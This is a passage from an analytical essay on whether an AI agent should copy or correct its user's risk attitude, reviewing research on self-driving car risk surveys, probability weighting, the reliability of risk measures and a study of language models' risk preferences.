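On average, people moved the car about two steps away from the vehicle with more passengers for each extra passenger. They accepted a slightly higher chance of a collision to reduce the number of people who might die in one. The results were similar when they imagined riding in the car themselves. In a follow-up, 92% of 108 participants knew that the middle position was the safest for them, so most weren't taking the extra risk by mistake.

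In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) repeated the comparison with almost 11,000 people in eight countries. The vast majority in every country weighed the severity of a crash against its probability, and preferences differed little between countries. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a common standard. But the experiments measured how people distribute small risks and don't provide a risk function that a developer could copy.

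Other evidence gives less support to Buchak's default. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reviews surveys about collisions, in one of which people wanted a car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the most wellbeing. But Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2017), in *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, found that reasoning behind a veil made people more willing to maximise total benefit, including in a self-driving car case. These answers don't refute the default, because it is a claim about how we ought to choose for strangers, but they give little sign that the public shares it.

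### How people choose for others

People don't seem to be consistently more cautious when they take risks for others than when they take them for themselves. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference in risk-taking between the two. People were more cautious for others in medical decisions but bolder in interpersonal ones. With money, they were bolder for others when the choice involved gains and more cautious when it involved losses.

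How people learn the odds also affects the risks they take for others. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, found that people chose more cautiously for others when they learned about gambles from experience. The effect disappeared when the odds were described to them instead. An agent trained on people's choices for others could therefore become more or less cautious depending on which choices its developer collected.

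Buchak discusses a different gap, between the risks people take themselves and the inequality they accept among others. In a study by Eric Nord, participants judging health outcomes gave about five times as much weight to the interests of the worst off as to those of the best off. Most were far less cautious about their own health, so a survey of personal gambles would not have revealed this concern for the worst off.

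### Consulting the people exposed

Many surveys ask the wrong people or the wrong question. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe* reports a worldwide poll that asked whether people would feel safe being driven in a car without a human driver, which is a question for passengers. *Does non-motorists' safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change* describes surveys in which the charity BikePGH asked pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh about sharing the road with self-driving cars. BikePGH got 321 responses in 2017, when it first sent the survey to its donor-members, and 796 in 2019. These surveys come closer to consulting the people at risk, though donors to a cycling charity are hardly typical of everyone who crosses a street.

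A developer can't infer how much risk people would accept, or for what benefit, from whether they feel safe. A better consultation would recruit people from the streets where the cars drive, including those who never ride in one. It could show them the odds and let them adjust the car's position or speed, as Krügel and Uhl did. Asking them separately about risks to themselves and about who should bear risk would reveal the gap that Nord found. Participants could then discuss their disagreements before a regulator turned the answers into limits on how cars may drive.

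Even an accurate average can hide who bears the risk and who benefits. Suppose a town has 900 people who ride in self-driving cars and 100 who cycle. A faster driving style saves each passenger ten minutes a day but raises each cyclist's annual chance of a serious injury from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If every passenger approves and every cyclist objects, a survey would show 90% support, even though the 10% who object would bear all the extra risk.

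Learning that the cyclists are bold wouldn't settle the matter either. A cyclist who weaves through heavy traffic to save time gets the benefit of that risk herself. Buchak thinks people may trade off their own worse prospects against better ones, but that their attitude doesn't entitle anyone else to shift benefits from one person to another. She leaves open whether we may take a risk on someone's behalf because we know they would accept it, or only because they have consented.

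Requiring every cyclist's consent would let any one of them keep the cars off the road. A town would probably have to settle for a vote, with a cap on the extra risk to any one person so that the cyclists have some protection if they lose.

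## Is probability weighting a preference or a mistake?

An agent that copies the user's or the public's risk attitude will usually copy some probability weighting along with it. If a user values each dollar equally and has the typical weights from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, her agent will pay $150 for a 10% chance of $1,000 whenever someone offers one, and lose an average of $50 each time. She may think that long shots are worth the money, but if she has misjudged what a 10% chance is worth, the agent repeats her mistake each time it buys one.

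Buchak shows that probability weighting can be reasonable, but not that people are expressing a reasonable attitude when they answer questions about gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues remark that it can be hard to tell risk weighting from simple errors in reasoning about probability. Economists have been trying to separate the two, but disagree about the results.

### The fourfold pattern

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that people tend to take risks for unlikely gains and play safe with likely ones, and do the opposite with losses. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern. For example, people will pay more than $1 for a 1% chance of winning $100, and also more than $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100. Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012) reviewed a large body of evidence that people don't weight probabilities linearly, and the research blog Data Colada puts the number of replications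 at dozens or possibly hundreds.

The pattern holds on average, though. More than half of the Cape Town employees in Harrison and Ross's study made choices consistent with expected utility, so an agent can't assume that its user weights probabilities at all.

Much of the evidence also comes from gambles with a single prize, such as a 10% chance of $25 and otherwise nothing. These gambles can show that people overvalue small chances. But they are a poor test of rank-dependent utility, because with one prize, weighting by rank and weighting each probability separately give the same value, w(p)u(x).

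### Does an outcome's weight depend on its rank?

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) tested the effect of rank directly in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, using gambles with three prizes. Suppose a gamble has a 30% chance of $24, a 30% chance of $18 and a 40% chance of some third prize. The experimenters raise the $24 to $29 and find how far they can cut the $18 before the person prefers the original gamble. The size of that cut shows how much weight she gives the chance of $24 relative to the chance of $18.

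For an expected-utility maximiser, the size of the third prize doesn't affect the cut. With rank-dependent weights it has a large effect, because $24 is the best prize when the third prize is $22 but only the second best when it is $31. The table compares the cuts that the typical weights imply, for someone who values each dollar equally, with the average cuts that 93 people accepted in a later version of the experiment (Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger, 2022, *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*).

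| Third prize | Cut implied by typical rank-dependent weights | Average cut people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $10.24 | $4.25 |
| $22 | $3.41 | $4.27 |
| $31 | $1.76 | $4.35 |

People's answers hardly changed. In the original study, standard estimates implied that raising the third prize above the $24 would reduce the cut by 22% to 46%. The actual changes were between +3% and −3%, and Bernheim and Sprenger ruled out anything above 7% with 95% confidence.

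These participants did weight probabilities, apparently without regard to rank. When Bernheim and Sprenger changed the probabilities but kept the ranks fixed, the answers implied a weighting function about 19% flatter between 40% and 70% than between 70% and 90%.

Weighting each probability separately, as the original 1979 version of prospect theory did, fits these answers better. But it also brings back the problem that splitting a prize into two slightly worse ones can raise a gamble's value. Bernheim and Sprenger tested this in another experiment and found that splitting a prize made people value the gamble less. They suggest that people dislike gambles with more outcomes because these are harder to understand.

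### The replies

Supporters of prospect theory have criticized the experiment. Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger’s Experiment*, argue that it captured mental shortcuts (heuristics) rather than preferences. For instance, a participant might cross out the third prize because it appears in both gambles, so it couldn't affect her answer. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger’s (2020) tests of rank dependence*, disputes both the results and their novelty. In his online appendix, he adds that the main experiment looked for rank dependence in a range where researchers already knew it was weak.

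The 2022 experiment was designed to meet such objections. It had seven versions with 89 to 111 people in each, and some versions multiplied the prizes by 16. In one set of tasks the third prize differed by a dollar between the two gambles, so people couldn't ignore it as identical in both. Averaged over all seven versions, the cuts were $4.47, $4.34 and $4.39 as the third prize rose from lowest to highest. The biggest difference in the direction that rank dependence predicts was about a fifth, in a version with hypothetical prizes. The typical weights imply that the cut should triple.

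This seems to answer the worry about crossing out well, and the worry about range fairly well. But the argument has continued, with Bernheim and Sprenger publishing a further defence in 2023 and Wakker (2024) accusing them of covering up earlier mistakes with "fallacies and miscitations".

Even if people did use shortcuts, agent designers still have a problem. An agent that asks its user about gambles will get answers produced by the same shortcuts, and it has no obvious way of recognising them.

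If Bernheim and Sprenger are right, rank-dependent utility is a doubtful model for an objective meant to match the user. An agent that learned the typical weights from one-prize questions would expect her to give up at most $1.76 in the last row of the table, when she would accept giving up more than twice that. Separate weights would predict her choices better, but they could also make the agent pay extra for a worse gamble, which no user wants. Her dislike of split prizes can similarly lead her to reject a better gamble because it has one more outcome.

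A designer might still reasonably use the rank-dependent formula, because it prevents blunders of this kind. The designer would then be tidying up the user's attitude rather than copying it. Buchak's theory still stands as an account of what a person may reasonably prefer, but it is less likely that ordinary users already have the attitudes it describes.

### Taking away the risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) removed the risk from the usual gambles to see whether the fourfold pattern would disappear. Participants saw 100 boxes. For example, ten might contain $25 each and the rest nothing. The lottery paid the contents of one box chosen at random. Oprea's "deterministic mirror" paid the total contents of all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is $2.50 for certain.

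A mirror pays the lottery's expected value for certain, so a risk attitude can't affect what it is worth. Anyone who prices this mirror at $4.65, as someone with typical probability weights would price the lottery, is offering $4.65 for a sure payment of $2.50.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, with the two sets in random order. They valued each one by choosing between it and a sure amount that rose in steps of a dollar. On average, the fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong, even though the people who made seemingly loss-averse choices could not have lost money in the mirrors.

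The same people tended to show the pattern in both. The correlation between a person's average deviation in lotteries and in mirrors was 0.62, counting deviations in the direction of prospect theory as positive. Oprea also sorted participants by whether they showed the pattern without risk, and whether risk made it stronger:

| Behaviour | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Showed the pattern in mirrors, and no more strongly in lotteries | 59% |
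| Showed it in mirrors, and more strongly in lotteries | 22% |
| Showed it only in lotteries | 14% |

Only the 14% behaved as one would expect if probability weighting were purely an attitude to risk. Oprea thinks most of the pattern comes from complexity, meaning the difficulty of working out what an option is worth. He concludes that policy shouldn't accommodate the pattern, and an agent designer who agreed would correct the weights.

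Oprea also found that changing the method people used to state prices changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. If an agent copied these valuations, much of what it copied would be an effect of how people were asked.

### Did the participants understand?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and reached a different conclusion. Simonsohn explains on Data Colada that 75% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued the mirrors at exactly their payoff but valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. If we count only these participants' answers, the typical probability weighting looks much more like an attitude to risk.

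Participants showed other signs of confusion. About 21% gave answers such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even those with no comprehension errors did this 12.4% of the time, more often than participants in any of the earlier studies.

Careless answers can also produce the fourfold pattern by themselves. The right price for a 10% mirror is $2.50, near the bottom of the $0 to $25 scale, so most wrong answers are too high. For a 90% mirror it is $22.50, near the top, so most wrong answers are too low. Suppose one person in five picks a price at random from the scale and everyone else answers correctly. The average price of the 10% mirror is then 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50, close to the $4.65 that the typical weights give for the lottery.

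In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules. Participants had to correct each mistake before going on, and their error rate on the mirror questions that could reveal confusion about the payoffs fell by more than half from the first question to the last. Only 10% gave the confused answer to all of them. He also points out that the result for the 25% depends on using medians. That group's mean valuations of the mirrors still deviated in the direction of prospect theory, and the correlation between mirror and lottery valuations was about as strong as before.

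Oprea makes a good case that his critics excluded too many participants. His defence of the averages is less convincing, because a few careless answers distort averages more than other measures. He notes that about three-quarters of all deviations were in the direction prospect theory predicts, but random answers would give a similar figure, since most of the available mistakes lie in that direction. People who are careless about lotteries are also likely to be careless about mirrors, which would produce some of the correlation between the two.

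Simple choices avoid part of this problem. If people choose between $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25, random answers push the result towards an even split rather than towards overvaluing the gamble. In an experiment of this type by Wu, participants took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries but not with mirrors. However, only about half took the 10% gamble, which is weak evidence of a taste for long shots. By contrast, Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices for mirrors and lotteries.

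Oprea says he never claimed that lotteries and mirrors are the same, only that complexity influences both. That claim is hard to reject, but it doesn't tell a designer how much probability weighting to correct. His critics' result doesn't settle the amount either, because a person can price every mirror correctly and still make mistakes about lotteries. As Oprea points out, a lottery may be harder to value than its mirror, since knowing the average payoff is enough to value the mirror but not the lottery.

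### Cognitive uncertainty

Some people may fully understand the gamble but be unsure what it is worth to them. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber call this cognitive uncertainty. In their data, people who were less sure of their answers responded less to differences in probability. Oprea lists their work among several theories that trace prospect theory's patterns to mental shortcuts or noisy valuation.

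The idea is that an unsure person mixes her estimate with a default guess, somewhere in the middle of the plausible answers. If λ is the share she gives to the default d, her stated value is:

V = (1 − λ) × average payoff + λd

Suppose λ is 0.34 and d is $8.80 for a gamble with a $25 prize. These numbers are only an illustration, but the result is very close to what the typical weights imply:

| Chance of $25 | Average payoff | Value with typical weights | Value for the unsure person |
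|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.50 | $4.65 | $4.64 |
| 25% | $6.25 | $7.27 | $7.12 |
| 75% | $18.75 | $14.21 | $15.37 |
| 90% | $22.50 | $17.80 | $17.84 |

An agent should treat these two users differently, though it would struggle to distinguish them by their answers. The unsure user doesn't especially like a 10% chance, and she would probably welcome help working out what it is worth. If the agent copied her weights, it would turn her uncertainty into a firm policy of buying long shots.

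Asking her how sure she is of her answers would help distinguish a preference from a mistake. If people who are confident of their answers show little probability weighting, hesitation probably explains most of the typical pattern. The question can't identify every mistake, though, because people can be confident and wrong. Hesitation doesn't prove a mistake either, since a person might be certain that she likes long shots but unsure exactly how much.

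### Do people want to be corrected?

A more direct approach is to show people that their choices conflict with a principle and see what they change. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants first chose which of six principles of rational choice they wanted used to make decisions for them. They then chose between gambles that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. Finally, those who had broken a principle they had chosen could change their choices, give up the principle, do both, or do neither.

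Participants wanted to follow each principle about 85% of the time. To check that they weren't agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite principles, which participants accepted only about 10% of the time. Endorsing a principle didn't make people any better at following it. When they saw a conflict between their choices and a principle, they changed their choices to fit the principle in 47% of cases, gave up the principle in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%.

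This is some of the best evidence that people regard such choices as errors, but only some of it concerns probability weighting. The six principles included transitivity (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C) and a rule against choosing a gamble that is worse in every respect. Rank-dependent utility obeys both of these but conflicts with two others, independence and branch independence, which are closely related to the sure-thing principle. In a shorter online study of independence, people who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to revise their choices to fit it. That is a little worrying, because ideally the people who revise would be those who thought hardest.

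Older evidence gives less support for correcting these choices. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied whether people accept the sure-thing principle after seeing arguments about it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, note that the study had only 29 participants and used hypothetical choices, but that recent experiments by Humphrey and Kruse support its findings with modern methods. Participants in those experiments often kept choices that broke the principle after reading arguments against them.

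Herweg and colleagues also ran a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, with 237 people in the main analysis. They left out the absurd opposite principles because they suspected these had made the standard ones look better. They called the principles "choice assistants" instead of rules, and let everyone reconsider all their choices, including people who had never endorsed the relevant principle. Only 40% endorsed branch independence, compared with 82% in the earlier study.

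About a quarter of the behaviour that Herweg and colleagues observed was a clear violation of the principle. In about 70% of these cases, people rejected the principle and kept their choices, while in the other 30% they endorsed it and corrected their choices.

These figures probably overstate people's attachment to probability weighting, because people had another reason to break the principles in these gambles. In one pair, option A was at least as likely as option B to pay any given amount or more. But there was a 20% chance that A would pay nothing while B would pay €30. Someone who hates regret might knowingly choose B to avoid it, and copying her probability weights wouldn't capture that reason.

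The experiments give little support to an agent that silently corrects everyone. Even in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, where participants had already endorsed the principle, they did not revise their choices to fit it in about half of the violations. But the experiments also give little support to copying every first answer. The large difference in support for branch independence suggests that many people have no settled view of the principle until someone presents it to them, and that the presentation then strongly influences their view.

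### Described odds and experienced odds

The experiments discussed so far told people the odds. In daily life people often learn the odds by trying things, and then they tend to underweight rare events instead of overweighting them. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

This is partly because small samples often leave out rare events. Suppose 5% of connections of a certain length fail, and a traveller has made ten of them. The chance that she has never missed one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so she may well book such connections as if they never failed. If an agent instead asked her to choose between gambles with stated odds, and she had the typical weights, she would give a 95% chance of success a weight of 0.79. The agent would then treat the 5% chance of failure as if it were about 21%.

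So an agent that learned from her booking history would be nearly indifferent to missed connections, while one that learned from a questionnaire would pay a lot to avoid them. Either could be described as copying her attitude. More data from other travellers wouldn't solve the problem, because 60 of every 100 travellers with ten such connections would also have missed none.

When the cause is a small sample, the traveller has a false belief about the odds, and the agent can correct for it without changing her attitude to risk. It can use the true 5%, or tell her the figure and see whether she changes her booking. A traveller who had missed ten connections out of 200 and still booked as if she never missed any would be a harder case. She has seen the true frequency, so her behaviour might reflect how little she minds missing a connection, or how quickly she forgets.

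Letting people sample a gamble before they choose removes the difficulty only if the sample is large. Bernheim and colleagues had participants draw from their gambles 18 times to help them understand the odds. This many draws works well for prizes with a 30% chance, but about 40% of people would never see a 5% event.

The gap counts against the idea that each person has one fixed set of probability weights for an agent to discover. If someone really likes long shots, she shouldn't become indifferent to them just because she learned the same odds in a different way.

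### How much of the weighting is error?

Estimates of how much probability weighting is a mistake range from almost all of it to almost none. In Oprea's experiment, about 97% of the fourfold pattern appears without any risk when every participant is counted, but none of it does for the median participant with a perfect comprehension score. Random answers from a fifth of participants would account for about 93% of the typical overvaluation of a 10% chance of $25, but only about 43% of the undervaluation of a 90% chance. This suggests that caution about likely gains is more likely to be a preference than the taste for long shots is, though an unsure person with a low default guess could produce both. The revision experiments can't be converted into a share because they count violations of principles and don't measure the size of anyone's probability weights.

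The answer may well differ from person to person. If so, an agent would need a test for its own user, and the existing experiments suggest one.

Oprea says that removing complexity from lotteries would powerfully complement removing risk from them, but that it is hard to know when one has succeeded. Experimenters could use his mirrors to check, simplifying the display until a participant priced the mirrors correctly and only then asking about risk.

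They could then offer something between a lottery and a mirror. Ten of the 100 boxes contain $25, as before, but the participant draws ten times, putting the box back each time, and receives the average of the ten amounts. That leaves a 35% chance of nothing, a 39% chance of $2.50 and a 26% chance of more. The average payoff is still $2.50, but most of the risk is gone. Someone with the typical weights values a single draw at $4.65 but the average of ten draws at only about $2.62, because there is almost no small chance of a large payoff left to overweight. But working out what the gamble is worth is no easier than before.

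The participant would choose twice between the boxes and a sure $3.50, once for a single draw and once for the average of ten draws. If she has a real preference for long shots, she should take the single draw but turn down the average. If she overvalues the boxes because she finds them hard to value, she should pick them both times. The experimenters would have to show her the chances of each possible average, since someone with a real preference for long shots who thought about the ten draws separately would also pick the boxes both times. They could then show her the two choices together, with an argument for changing them and an argument for keeping them. An agent would have good reason to copy a taste for long shots that persisted through these steps, and to ask before acting on one that didn't.

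## Do people have a stable risk attitude to copy?

An agent measures its user's risk attitude on one day, by one method, and then applies it on other days to other choices. Copying the attitude makes sense only if something about the user stays the same across those days and choices. Rough consistency would be enough, such as a user being more cautious than most people both when she answers a questionnaire and when she books a flight a year later.

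### How researchers measure risk attitudes

A price list is a column of choices between a safer and a riskier option, in which the riskier one gradually becomes more attractive. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the best-known version in 2002. Its safer option pays $2.00 or $1.60, and its riskier option pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both have the same chance of paying the larger amount, which rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. These are the middle rows:

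| Chance of the larger amount | Average payoff of the safer option | Average payoff of the riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 |
| 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |

The averages are equal when 1.60 + 0.40p = 0.10 + 3.75p, so p is about 45%. A risk-neutral person therefore takes the safer option in the first four rows and switches at 50%. Someone who waits until 70% is risk averse, and someone who switches at 30% is risk seeking.

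Researchers can also show people unrelated pairs of gambles, as Harrison and Ross did in Cape Town. A typical pair might be a 40% chance of $60 or an 80% chance of $25. The analyst can learn very little from one answer, so they fit a curve to dozens of answers.

A much quicker method is to ask people to rate how willing they are to take risks in general, from 0 to 10. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports that financial companies often use questions like this to meet the legal requirements for selling investments. But the answer has no units, so an agent can't work out from a 7 how many dollars the user would give up to avoid a gamble.

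Finally, researchers can count risky things people have done, for example by asking how many cigarettes they smoke a day. An agent with access to old bookings could count risky choices without asking. But Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* that such records also depend on opportunity, since owning a car gives people more chances to drive dangerously. Similarly, a traveller who has never booked a tight connection may just live near an airport that doesn't offer any.

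### Do the methods agree?

Frey and colleagues gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults in day-long sessions in Basel and Berlin. In 22 of the measures, people described themselves, and eight counted risky activities such as smoking and gambling. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, including price lists and a game in which players earn money by pumping up a simulated balloon but lose the money if the balloon bursts.

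The average correlation between self-descriptions and tasks was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If scores follow a bell curve, someone in the more cautious half on one measure has about a 52% chance of being in the more cautious half on the other. The tasks were also barely correlated with each other, averaging 0.08, compared with 0.20 among the self-descriptions. Self-descriptions were more closely related to people's risky activities (0.13) than the tasks were (0.03). These results count against trusting the tasks more because they involve real money, as some economists do.

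Frey and colleagues ranked all the participants on every measure to see whether different tasks put people in the same order, even if some tasks made everybody look timid. The rankings from different tasks agreed only slightly more than random rankings would.

All 1,507 participants were also more risk averse than a risk-neutral player in the balloon game, but only 21% were in a card game. Players had to learn the balloon's odds as they went along, so some of their caution may have come from not knowing the odds. Prospect theory's parameters weren't consistent either, with correlations of only 0.01 to 0.12 between tasks when estimated separately from three of them. The typical participant weighted losses more heavily than gains in two lottery tasks, but less than half as heavily as gains in the card game.

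The self-descriptions and activities did have something in common. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor, a single score for whatever the measures share, and separate factors for areas such as health, investment, recreation and driving. The general factor accounted for 61% of the variation that their model explained. In *Risk Preference*, Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) compare this to mental illness, where a general factor captures about half of the variation in symptoms. But the model explained only 31% of the variation in the 39 measures, so the general factor accounted for about 19% of the total. It accounted for little or none of the variation in the tasks.

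Self-descriptions may agree because people have a fixed image of themselves, accurate or not. Frey and colleagues respond to this objection with evidence on impulsivity, a related trait. Self-descriptions of impulsivity correlate at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who know the person, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. This is fairly reassuring, although friends may have adopted some of the person's self-image.

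### Stakes and real money

Holt and Laury found that people chose more cautiously when the real prizes were much larger, but that large hypothetical prizes made little difference. A stable risk attitude could explain the added caution with larger real prizes. A person with the flattening curve from the first section, u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), would switch at 50% on the original list, as a risk-neutral person would. If every prize were 90 times as large, she would not switch until 90%. Her curve is the same in both cases, but an agent that had seen only her choices between small prizes could not tell how cautious she is about large ones.

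The difference between real and hypothetical money is a bigger problem for an agent, because no utility curve can account for it. An agent can't easily offer its user real gambles for hundreds of dollars, so its questions about large stakes will be hypothetical.

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2005) pointed out that participants in the original experiment saw the lists in a fixed order, with small real prizes first, then large hypothetical ones, then large real ones, so their earlier choices could have influenced the later ones. Holt and Laury had repeated the small list at the end as a check and got similar answers, but people may have repeated their earlier answers just to be consistent. An agent that asks a user the same question twice in one sitting would have the same problem.

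### Domains and time

Bagaïni and colleagues combined data from 33 long-running studies with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk attitudes. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. Correlations were higher when both measures concerned the same domain, such as investment or driving, and sharing a domain explained more of the variation in correlations than any other factor in the analysis. A user's willingness to gamble with money is therefore a weak guide to how much risk she would take with her health.

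They also estimated each measure's reliability, meaning the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. It was 0.61 on average for self-descriptions and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. If scores follow a bell curve, we can work out what would happen to the most cautious third of people if they took the same measure again soon afterwards:

| Measure | Reliability | Still in the most cautious third | Now in the boldest third |
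|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 0.61 | 60% | 10% |
| Behavioural task | 0.25 | 44% | 24% |
| Random answers | 0 | 33% | 33% |

The tasks had low reliability even though most combined several choices, while most of the self-descriptions were single questions. Tasks about insurance were the least reliable, at 0.21. Counts of risky activities varied much more in reliability, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical behaviour, so an agent could learn something lasting from some habits but very little from others.

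A person's earlier and later answers also agree substantially less as the years between them increase. Self-descriptions are most stable in middle age, so an agent should probably check more often with a user of 20 than with one of 50. Over shorter periods, self-descriptions are fairly stable. When Frey and colleagues retested 109 people after six months, the correlation between the two sessions was 0.68 for self-descriptions and 0.46 for tasks. It was 0.85 for the general factor, which is good evidence that people have some lasting attitude to risk, even if no single question measures it well.

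### Is the instability just measurement error?

A person with a stable risk attitude will still give inconsistent answers if she misreads a question or gets bored. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed methods to correct for such measurement error and applied them to repeated surveys of Caltech students, who earned money for their choices. When they repeated three classic experiments with these corrections, the results changed substantially.

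The correction relies on measuring the same thing twice. Suppose a person's two answers are X₁ = x + e₁ and X₂ = x + e₂, where x is her attitude and e₁ and e₂ are errors. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to x, anything the two answers have in common across many people must come from x. The correlation between the answers is then the measure's reliability. Errors reduce the correlation between two different measures as follows:

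observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

This can be applied roughly to the averages from Bagaïni and colleagues:

| Pair of measures | Observed correlation | Highest possible with this much error | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two self-descriptions | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| A self-description and a task | about 0.10 | 0.39 | about 0.26 |

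On these figures, measurement error could explain most of the disagreement among tasks, but not the disagreement between tasks and self-descriptions. Even the explanation for tasks is doubtful, because most of the tasks in the long-running studies were about money. Frey and colleagues used a wider range, and the same rough correction raises the agreement among their tasks only from 0.08 to 0.17. They also warn that the correction can greatly exaggerate correlations when measures are this unreliable. When they corrected their own data, the gap between tasks and self-descriptions remained. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

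The correction can also miss errors that people repeat. If a user misunderstands a price list in the same way both times, it will count her misunderstanding as part of her risk attitude. Careless answers can also bias the results, because random choices look like risk seeking in most tasks, as *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) explains. An agent could therefore mistake a distracted user for a risk-seeking one.

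Even a perfect correction for measurement error would help a researcher more than an agent, because it can show how closely two attitudes are related across a thousand people but can't remove the error from any one person's answers. Suppose people value a coin flip for $100 at $42 on average, and a user's answers imply that she values it at $30. With a reliability of 0.25, the best estimate of her true value is 42 − 0.25 × 12 = $39. An agent that took the $30 literally would probably give up much more expected money to avoid risk than she wants.

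### Predicting what advice people want

Risk measures could be useful to an agent if they predicted what people want from it, even if they disagreed with each other. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested this in September with 547 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to do 30 things, such as take a skydiving class or move to a city far from their family. They also filled in three price lists, choosing between a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10 and sure amounts from $0 to $10. Each participant had a one in ten chance of receiving a bonus based on their choices.

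Of these people, 254 then described two risky dilemmas from their own lives. One person was considering an expensive retraining course that might waste their time and money. For each dilemma, participants compared two unlabelled replies, one from Grok 4.20, which tends to give bold advice, and one from GPT 5.6 Terra, which tends to be cautious. They rated their preference from −2 for the cautious model's reply to +2 for the bold model's.

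People with bolder survey scores liked the bold replies more, but only slightly. An extra point on the survey went with a shift of 0.17 in their preference. Survey scores ranged from 1.5 to 5.4, so the predicted difference between the boldest and the most cautious person is about 0.66. That is smaller than the standard deviation of people's preferences, which was 0.96. The price lists had no detectable relationship with preferences. The table shows how much of the variation in these preferences each measure explained, for people and for the language models that took the same tests:

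| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.7% | 27.8% |
| Price lists | 0.1% | 4.7% |

Only the survey results were statistically significant. Among people, 1.7% is far too little for an agent to work out from a survey what advice a particular user wants.

The other 293 participants wrote replies to four of the first group's dilemmas. Neither the survey nor the price lists detectably predicted how risky their advice was, although the survey did slightly predict the advice people wanted for themselves.

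Some people may also have preferred one model's style to the other's. Fish and colleagues tested for this by having five models rewrite a sample of the replies in their own styles. This made little difference, but the raters in that test were models. People who enjoy reading bold advice also won't necessarily follow it.

Fish and colleagues also tested 54 models and kept the 29 that were competent with gambles and gave consistent answers. Survey scores predicted both which replies a model preferred and how risky its own advice was, while lottery choices predicted neither. Fish and colleagues describe the survey's predictive power as amplified in models compared with people, but much of that difference could be due to smaller measurement error. Each model answered every survey question ten times and rated replies to all 508 dilemmas, whereas each person answered the survey once and rated replies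 to two dilemmas.

The small price lists were a poor test for models, which often treated them as arithmetic and chose the option with the higher average payoff. Models differed more when the prizes were at least $1,000, but their choices still didn't predict their advice. For example, Claude Opus 5 gave itself a 5 out of 7 for going whitewater rafting, but took a guaranteed $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million. Grok 4.20 gave itself a 6 and took the gamble. Fish and colleagues suggest that Claude may be open to new experiences but cautious about money. But they found a similar mismatch using only the survey's financial questions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

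All 29 models preferred the cautious replies on average, including Grok 4.20, which had written the bold ones. The models' mean rating was −1.35, compared with −0.45 for people.

Fish and colleagues also checked whether the models' advice reflected the attitude of the person asking. Each extra point on a model's survey score raised its chance of recommending the riskier option by about 5 percentage points. An extra point on the user's score raised it by about 3, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two estimates are too close to show that the model's attitude matters more than the user's. The models were given only the text of the dilemma, and there is no clear sign that they could detect the user's attitude from it.

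### What an agent can take from its user

An agent can reasonably ask its user roughly how cautious to be, but it shouldn't rely on a curve fitted to her choices between gambles. The curve is more precise, but its values would often change if she answered again or took a different test. The agent would also be applying it to decisions the test didn't cover, such as those about flights and investments.

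Three levels of risk attitude are probably enough. The five-class menu that Clatterbuck and colleagues propose uses the right kind of question, but a single answer isn't reliable enough to sort people that finely. With a reliability of 0.61, about 40% of the most cautious third would leave that group if they answered again, and more people would change class if there were five.

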